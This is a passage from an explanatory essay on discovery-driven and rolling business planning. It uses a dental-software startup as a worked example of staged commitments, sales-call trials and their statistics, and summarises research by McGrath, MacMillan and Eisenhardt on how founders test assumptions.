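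The example's prices favour this answer, because a stage costs 10 if the company adds it later, while the second and third stages cost 15 and 20 if it buys them at the start. But Sonal and colleagues say that adding steps later is typically more expensive. With their other figures unchanged, the company should buy all three stages at once if the package costs less than 17.5, which is 10 for each of the 1.75 stages it expects to use. Similarly, suppose the dental founders might need a sales office for up to three months, at 1,000 euros a month, but expect to need it for 1.75 months on average. They should sign a three-month contract only if it costs less than 1,750 euros.

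Paying in advance also affects when to stop. A company that has completed two stages and could sell its find for 70 should drill the third if it has already paid for access, but not if access would cost another 10. It should stop and sell if the find is worth more than 80 in the first case, or more than 60 in the second. The same rational escalation makes a half-finished launch worth completing.

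Longer plans are more valuable when a few results are enormous. Suppose the average result is 100, and the next stage costs 10 to open and 10 to carry out. For an exponential distribution, where very large results are rare, a firm that has already paid to open the stage should continue if it has less than 230 in hand, and a firm that hasn't should continue only if it has less than 161. For a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.5, where a few results are far larger than the rest, these limits are 1,481 and 370. A venture that could become huge therefore has more reason to secure its later steps early. But the model is purely theoretical and assumes that the firm knows the odds at every stage.

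### Starting from the required profit

Rita McGrath and Ian MacMillan described a rolling plan for new businesses in *Discovery-Driven Planning* (1995). An ordinary business plan forecasts sales, subtracts costs and arrives at a profit. McGrath and MacMillan reverse the order:

1. Decide how much profit would make the venture worthwhile.
2. Work back to the sales, customers and activities that this profit requires.
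3. List the assumptions behind those figures, and rank them.
4. Set milestones that test the assumptions, and hold back each large expense until the relevant test is done.

IdeaScale's *Discovering perfectly predictable mistakes before you make them* suggests defining success as a figure to reach in three to five years. Founders use the figure to find out what they need to learn, and they don't have to believe they will reach it.

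McGrath and MacMillan work through the example of Kao, a Japanese soap maker considering selling floppy disks. To add 4 billion yen of profit at a 10 per cent margin, Kao needs 40 billion yen of sales, or 250 million disks at 160 yen each. Its managers can then ask whether a newcomer could sell that many. McGrath and MacMillan also discuss Euro Disney, whose planners assumed that visitors would stay about four days, as they did at Disney's other parks. The new park had about a third as many rides as Disney World, and visitors stayed about two days. McGrath (2015), in *July 2015 Newsletter*, contrasts testing such assumptions with the usual practice of trying to prove projections right.

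Suppose the dental founders would be satisfied with a profit of 15,000 euros a month. They spend 25,000, so they need 40,000 euros of sales, or 400 clinics paying 100 euros each.

The founders plan to win 400 clinics by phone, with one person making 20 calls a day. If one call in 20 succeeds, this will take 8,000 calls, or a little under two years. If one in 60 succeeds, it will take 24,000 calls, or nearly five years. At about 420 calls a month, the caller would win 21 clinics a month in the first case and 7 in the second. At 21 a month, the founders' cash would never fall below 260,000 euros, but at 7 they would run out of money in month 26.

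The success rate of the calls therefore matters far more than most details in the plan, and the founders should test it early. Cooper, McGrath and MacMillan (2008), in *Putting Discovery-Driven Planning to Work*, recommend ranking the uncertainties and then building the milestones around them. For the dental venture, the result might look like this:

| Assumption | Test | Expense that waits for the result |
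| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinics will pay 100 euros a month | Ask ten clinics to pay for the first month now | Building a billing system |
| One call in 20 succeeds | Make 200 calls | Hiring a caller for a year |
| Under 2% of clinics cancel each month | Follow the first 50 clinics for six months | Opening in a second country |

Founders with a theory of why clinics should pay will find it easier to fill in the first column. The tests are worth running only if a bad result would make the founders change the plan or stop.

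### What 200 calls can show

The trial takes one person ten days. It should bring in about 10 customers if one call in 20 succeeds and about 3 if one in 60 does. The actual numbers will vary by chance, and the next table shows by how much.

| Customers from 200 calls | Chance if one call in 20 succeeds | Chance if one in 60 succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 or fewer | 1% | 57% |
| 4 or 5 | 5% | 31% |
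| 6 | 6% | 7% |
| 7 to 9 | 33% | 5% |
| 10 or more | 55% | 0.2% |

If the founders get ten customers, they can practically rule out a rate of one in 60, and if they get three, they can practically rule out one in 20. Six customers would be about equally likely at either rate. If they decide in advance to hire a caller only if they get at least seven, they have a 12 per cent chance of wrongly holding back if the true rate is one in 20, and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly hiring if it is one in 60. With 400 calls and a minimum of 12 customers, these chances fall to 2 and 4 per cent, so if they get six customers, it would be sensible to keep calling for ten more days.

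The trial can distinguish between two rates that differ by a factor of three, but it can't measure the rate precisely. Even after ten customers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 37 to one in 11, so reaching 400 clinics could take between about 4,500 and 14,600 calls. The founders know enough to hire one caller but not to promise an investor a date, and they can narrow the range as the caller makes more calls.

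The trial calls also have to resemble the later ones. If the founders begin with clinics they already know, or are more persuasive than the person they will hire, the trial will make the plan look better than it is. They should pick clinics at random from the full list and have someone like the future caller make at least half of the calls.

### Working on one problem at a time

Founders with a rolling plan act on the next step, but a venture usually has several unsolved problems at once. In *Decision weaving*, Ott and Eisenhardt (2020) studied how founders divide their attention among these problems. They compared three pairs of similar ventures and interviewed the founders repeatedly over four years. Each pair was in a different *two-sided market*, where a firm has to attract two groups that need each other, such as clinics and patients on a booking site. Some of the ventures formed a coherent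 strategy, survived and grew, while similar ones struggled.

The successful founders concentrated on one part of the strategy at a time and took small steps on the others. They moved on from a part once they had stopped learning much about it, even if it wasn't perfect. The dental founders might spend two months on what clinics will pay, while taking payment by bank transfer and asking the dental supplier for one trial referral. Once new conversations stopped changing their view of the price, they would turn to sales.

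Ott, who summarised the study for the Strategic Management Society, writes that none of these habits was enough alone. Founders who focused on only one part often got distracted or moved on too early. Ott suggests that deliberately postponing a problem helps people notice useful information about it while they work on something else.

This may explain an apparent conflict with laboratory experiments by Kagan and colleagues. In those experiments, people who had to finish one part of a task before starting the next did worse when the parts depended on each other. The founders Ott and Eisenhardt studied also focused on one part, but they made some progress on the others and could still adjust them.

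### Testing before committing, and then waiting

In *Parallel Play*, McDonald and Eisenhardt (2020) followed five ventures that entered the same new market in 2007. Each was building a website where amateur investors could share advice and follow the most skilled among them. The ventures were about the same size, and their founders had similar backgrounds. The successful ones tested their assumptions, committed to a broad outline of the business, then paused before filling in the details.

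The most successful venture, which the researchers call Zeus, copied a rival's user interface and bought in its data analysis. It released a basic version and watched who used it. According to *Parallel Play*, the Stanford Technology Ventures Program's account of the study, the team found that many more of its users were professional or aspiring money managers than it had realised. It then built the business around connecting them with clients who wanted low fees. A weaker venture, Icarus, wrote its own interface and data-collection software. This used up most of its first funding, and it launched a prototype later than Zeus.

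The dental founders could copy a standard calendar, connect it to their reminders and watch which clinics use it most. If these turn out to be orthodontists, whose patients come every few weeks, the founders will have learned something they might not have thought to test. But they can wait and watch only if they have money left. Zeus may have been able to pause partly because it spent little early on.

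*Measure twice cut once* (Tidhar and Eisenhardt, 2021) describes a similar pattern. Ventures that reached profitable growth were slow to design their business models and then sped up, while less successful ones designed them quickly, grew fast at first and then faded. This is a reason not to judge a founder's method by the first year's sales.

These researchers interviewed founders as events unfolded, so they relied less on memory than most accounts of successful companies do. But their samples are tiny. Suppose that in each of three pairs, one venture has a certain habit and the other doesn't, and the habit has no effect. The chance that the more successful venture has it in all three pairs is still one in eight. If the researchers look at 20 unrelated habits of this kind, there is a 93 per cent chance that at least one will be found in the more successful venture in every pair.

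Eisenhardt (2021), in *What is the Eisenhardt Method, really?*, explains that such studies are meant to build theories. Researchers choose the cases deliberately and revise the theory until it fits them, so the theory still has to be tested on other ventures. Eisenhardt is also an author of all three studies, so they don't confirm each other independently. The studies offer good ideas about how to run a rolling plan but little evidence of how much faster it would make a typical venture grow.

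### How rolling plans fail

Founders may list their assumptions but test only the easy ones, or leave out an important one. The calculation of 8,000 calls, for instance, assumes that no clinic ever cancels. If 2 per cent cancelled each month, the venture would take about 24 months instead of 19 to reach 400 clinics when adding 21 a month, and would level off at 350 when adding 7. Founders can look for such gaps by changing each figure in the plan to a bad but believable one and checking whether they would still reach the target.

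Founders may also revise the plan without a good reason, for example after one unlucky month. If the true success rate is one in 20, a month with 200 calls will bring seven customers or fewer 21 per cent of the time, so that result isn't enough reason to rewrite the sales script. Three customers or fewer would be, since this happens less than 1 per cent of the time. Writing down the old assumption, the result and the new assumption side by side helps founders see when a change isn't based on a result.

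Finally, founders may mistake the target for a forecast. The figure of 400 clinics is based on the profit the founders want, not on how many clinics are likely to sign up. In *Innovation Killers* (2008), Clayton Christensen and two co-authors describe a similar problem inside large companies. Project teams know what numbers they need to win funding, so they revise their assumptions until they get them. Christensen and his co-authors recommend discovery-driven planning because everyone can see the required figures from the start and can argue about whether the assumptions are true.

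Founders who use this method may still be tempted to fit their assumptions to the target. Suppose the trial brings in six customers, or one for every 33 calls. The founders would then need about 13,300 calls, or more than two and a half years of one person's work. They might write "one in 20 after more practice" just to keep the plan under two years. They could instead make another 200 calls, try selling through the dental supplier, or raise the price to 200 euros, which would halve the number of clinics they need but probably also lower the success rate. Each of these changes would need its own test before they hired anyone.
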